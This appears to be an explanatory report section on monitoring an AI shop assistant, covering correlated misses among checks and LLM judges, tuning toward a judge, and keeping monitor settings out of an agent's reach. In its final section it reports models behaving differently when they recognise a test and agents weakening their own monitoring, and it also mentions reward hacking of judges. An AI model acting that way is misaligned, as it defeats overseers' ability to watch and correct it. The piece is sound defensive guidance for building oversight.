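Random samples are nearly useless for finding rare, severe errors. If an assistant reveals another customer's order once in 100,000 requests, staff who read 100 random replies a day will find one case about every 1,000 days. An assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day will make the error about 100 times in that period.

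To check whether tone has changed, the shop could show staff pairs of replies to similar questions, one from this month and one from a year ago, with the dates hidden, and ask which is more flattering, colder or pushier. An LLM judge can compare more pairs, but the shop would have to use the same version of the judge for both sets of replies.

### Checks that miss the same faults

Since every check misses something, organisations often use several in a row. Suppose three checks each catch 80% of faults and their mistakes are independent. Of 1,000 faults, the first check misses 200, the second misses 40 of those and the third misses eight, so 0.8% get through.

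Now suppose that one fault in ten is invisible to all three checks, perhaps because they all read the same log and it doesn't record those faults. Those 100 faults all get through. If each check still catches 800 of the 1,000, it misses one in nine of the other 900, and about one of those gets past all three. In total, about 101 faults get through, more than twelve times the original estimate. A fourth check of the same kind would catch about one more. A different kind of check that caught only half of all faults, including half of the invisible ones, would catch about 50 of the 101.

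Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks miss the same actions, using 1,119 written examples of actions an AI agent might take, 560 of which a check should block. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of those 560 and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the roughly 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. The difference between the two pairs is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are roughly 0.5% to 2.6% for the rules and judge and 3.5% to 7.4% for the two judges.

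A check's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to other checks. An extra package of rules cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that three LLM judges had missed. Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap in the judges' misses came from shared blind spots and how much from cases that were simply hard.

The results probably also overstate how well the rules work. The developers had added some of the rules after seeing cases that are in the test, and the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from an unfamiliar field. The test also didn't involve anyone trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

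In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether sending an action to a person counted as catching it, so the shop should count a held reply as caught only if its staff would stop it. One supplier also answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version of the judge from the one Yang had requested, so a tester should record which version answered each call.

Using judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

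9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, but the people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" are debatable. The models Kohli used are also now old.

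Newer models' errors may be no more independent, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, faster type of automated judge.

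Agreement between checks can't reveal what they all miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find. Suppose one check finds 40 real faults, another finds 45, and 36 of those faults are found by both. If the checks were independent, there would be about 40 × 45 / 36 = 50 faults in total. Together they found 49 different faults, so only one would be missing. But the calculation leaves out any faults that neither check could detect, and there could be hundreds of them.

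The best remedy for checks that miss the same faults is to combine checks that use different evidence, such as payment rules, an LLM judge, customer complaints and later outcomes. The tester should record which checks caught each planted fault, because separate detection rates don't show how much the checks overlap. Someone who didn't build the checks should choose some of the faults, because the builders are likely to plant the kinds they already had in mind.

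### Optimising for the gate

A check can also become less useful because people work towards it, even honestly. Suppose the shop's developers try 20 versions of the assistant's instructions that are all equally good, and chance moves each test score by about 1 point. They will submit the version with the highest score, which will be about 1.9 points above its true level. Testing that version on fresh questions removes this kind of error.

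New questions don't remove a fault in the judge. If the judge favours long, confident replies, the developers will gradually select instructions that produce them, and the same judge will favour those replies on new questions too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging across several judges can suppress errors peculiar to one judge, but not errors that they all share.

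The shop should keep one measure that the developers don't use for tuning, such as human grades on conversations they never see. If the judge's approval rate rises over several releases while the human grades stay the same, the developers have probably learned to satisfy the judge. Live monitors need the same protection, because a team whose manager praises it for having few alerts can reduce them by raising the threshold. The manager should therefore look at missed faults as well.

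### Separate permissions and owners

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a drill may not carry over to ordinary use. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A monitor is therefore unreliable if the system it monitors can change it.

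The shop should keep thresholds, alert settings and the list of people to notify out of the assistant's reach, as it does with the action record. It should also keep them out of reach of any coding agent that works on the assistant, because that agent may otherwise have the developers' full permissions. A separate system, with its own credentials, should raise an alarm when the monitor's settings change or its readings stop. The shop can test this by trying to switch off a monitor with the agent's credentials. The attempt should fail, and someone should be alerted.

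People need separate roles too. If the developer who wants to release a model can also lower its pass mark, the gate depends on that person's restraint. Naveed and colleagues recommend specifying who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts and who can change its settings. In a small company, the head of customer service could be responsible for the refund monitor and approve changes to it, while the developers maintain the software.

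The owner should also decide when to test the monitor again. Naveed and colleagues list how to test monitors systematically and retire them safely among the field's open problems. A sensible minimum is to repeat the planted faults after every change to the model, the data or the monitor. If the lender adds a new application form in June, a monitor that passed its tests in January may still be reading data from the old form.
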